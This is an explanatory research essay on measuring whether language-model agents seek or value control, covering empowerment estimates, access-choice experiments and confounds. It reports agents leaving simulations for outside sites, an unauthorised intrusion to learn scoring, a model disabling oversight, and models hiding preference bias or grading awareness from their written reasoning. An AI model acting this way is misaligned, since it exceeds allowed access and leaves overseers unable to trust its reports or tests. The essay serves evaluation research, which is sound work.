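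One study tested GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, o3 and Qwen2.5-32B on WebArena, a set of simulated websites. On three of the four sites, models with higher estimated empowerment usually earned more task reward. The shopping site showed no such relationship, perhaps because its tasks depended on reasoning about prices. On a copy of Reddit, Qwen left the simulation for outside websites in about 40% of its runs. This raised its estimated empowerment but didn't help with its tasks.

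They also tested three sizes of Qwen2.5 on simulated customer service. On airline tasks, the larger models had higher empowerment estimates and earned more reward. On retail tasks, where all three rarely succeeded, the smaller models had higher estimates because they made up invalid commands and received a variety of error messages. The commands changed what the models observed without giving them any useful influence, as with the mirror in the observatory.

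In the experiment most relevant to control, agents had to find login details on a hidden page before they could manage an online shop. GPT-4o with a memory of its previous step logged in on 137 of 182 tasks. Typing valid login details scored an average of 0.268 bits, and typing invalid ones −0.094. True mutual information can't be negative, so the second figure reflects error in the estimate. Song and colleagues suggest using the method to flag moments when an agent gains access, without listing every kind of access in advance.

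That would be useful for monitoring, but it wouldn't reveal a desire for control. The agents needed the password to do their jobs, and Song and colleagues say that high empowerment doesn't necessarily mean an agent seeks power. The measure can also miss an agent that seeks power consistently. Suppose an agent logs in on half of its visits, and the only thing that matters later is whether the account is open. Typing the password raises the probability of an open account from 0.5 to 1, which scores 1 bit. If the agent logs in on every visit, the probability is already 1 before anyone sees what it typed, so the score is 0.

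Unused access causes a similar problem. Yang and colleagues explain effective empowerment with two agents locked in separate rooms, where only one agent has a key. They say the agent with the key has more empowerment even if it chooses to stay inside. The key does increase the maximum influence the agent could have, but it doesn't change the influence of the agent's actual behaviour if the agent never uses it. EELMA might therefore give a low score to an agent that guarded an unused key in the third test.

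### Whether language models value having a choice

An appendix to *Value Leakage* (2026) comes closer to separating the value of a choice from its usefulness. The researchers asked models to send a small amount of bitcoin with a tool that always returned an error, and counted how many times each model tried before giving up. In most conditions they named the recipient, and in one they let the model choose. They ran each condition 50 times.

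Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro made more attempts when they could choose the recipient than in any other condition, including when the researchers assigned them the same recipients they chose. The researchers concluded that having a choice made these two models more persistent. For GPT-5.5, free choice ranked ninth of 15 conditions, so the effect isn't common to all language models.

Persistence after choosing is weak evidence of a desire for control, because the models gave up nothing to get the choice, and those that were free to choose could also try a different recipient when the first one failed. A stronger test would let the model either choose between two recipients it likes equally or accept an assigned one of the same kind, and would gradually increase what it must give up to choose.

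*Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?* (2026) infers how much language models will pay for something from a series of choices, and examines whether different prompts change the result. An experimenter could use the same method to measure how much of its budget an agent will give up for extra access. For example, a coding agent that has to read one file could choose between a read-only account and an administrator account that uses more of its budget. The price at which it stopped choosing the administrator account would be its switching price in the first test.

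The experimenter should have the agent do the job, not just ask which account it would choose. *Agent-ValueBench* (2026) compared models' multiple-choice answers with their behaviour as agents facing the same value conflicts, and found that the two could differ considerably.

### Other explanations for a positive result

An agent may have a use for control that the experimenter overlooked. A coding agent might choose the administrator account because other jobs have suddenly required more access. The prompt can also give an agent a reason to seek control. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, 2025) describes an experiment in which a model was told to achieve its goal at all costs, and then found out that its developers wanted something else. If such a model disables its oversight, it may be following the instruction. The paper recommends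 control conditions and explicit alternative explanations for experiments of this kind.

*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by the AI evaluation organisation METR, reports that agents in an unauthorised intrusion seemed driven mainly by wanting to understand how they were scored. This doesn't establish an intrinsic drive, because understanding the scoring could help them get a passing score. An experimenter could test for one by fixing the score in advance, telling the agents that it is fixed, and seeing whether they still try to find out how the scoring works.

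Habits from training are harder to rule out. A habit should fade with further experience, but developers usually keep a language model's weights fixed while people use it. An experimenter can instead train a copy on many tasks where extra access never helps. For comparison, the same training could also discourage a harmless habit of similar strength, such as always choosing the first account on a list. If the preference for access lasts much longer than the harmless habit, habit alone becomes a less likely explanation. The experimenter should also repeat the tests at several stages of training, since the MiniGrid agents often didn't behave as the theory predicts for fully trained agents.

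Developers could also investigate how the preference arose. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* describes METR's proposal to ask whether particular training runs reinforced an agent's misbehaviour. If a training run rewarded agents for completing tasks that required extra access, the preference may have begun as a means to success. Knowing this origin wouldn't show whether the preference had since become a final desire.

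Language models also learn from people's writing, which includes many stories about prisoners who want freedom and machines that resist being switched off. Given a prompt that resembles such a story, a model may continue it as those stories usually go. *The Shadow Self* (2026) tested 21 language-model agents in harmless-looking scenarios and found that the persona in the prompt, and whether the prompt presented the situation as real, could substantially change how often they misbehaved. An experimenter should therefore repeat each test with different personas and with neutral labels such as "account A" and "account B". If the agent gives something up for control only when it plays a captive robot, the preference is part of the role. A preference that appears under every description meets the criterion, even if the agent learned it from novels.

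An agent that won't give up anything for more control may not understand the choice. Summerfield and colleagues distinguish an agent's tendency to do something from its ability to do it. Mistry and Liljeholm had their student participants practise until they could estimate each machine's outcome probabilities to within 0.2, and only then tested their preferences. Similarly, an experimenter could ask a coding agent to list what each account allows before offering it a choice between them.

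A capable model that understands the choice may also recognise it as a test, and might then choose the read-only account because that looks like the right answer. Reading its reasoning may not reveal this. *Value Leakage* cites Anthropic's reports on Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Mythos 5, which describe models taking account of how training would grade them without mentioning it in their written reasoning.

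The main experiments in *Value Leakage* show a similar gap between what models write and what they do. The models' preferences biased choices that were meant to be random, and the models rarely admitted it. When the researchers asked GPT-5.5 to choose between two leisure activities at random, the correlation between its stated preferences and its choices was 0.82. When it was given a clock as a source of randomness, it often decided how to interpret the time only after seeing it, and the correlation was still 0.53. With a coin-flip tool, which leaves less room for interpretation, the correlation fell to 0.14.

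An experimenter therefore has to rely mainly on the agent's choices, and should offer the same choice during ordinary work as in an obvious test. If the agent takes the read-only account in the test but gives something up to get the administrator account at work, the test has underestimated its preference. The agent may also make the same choice in both settings because it recognised both as tests.
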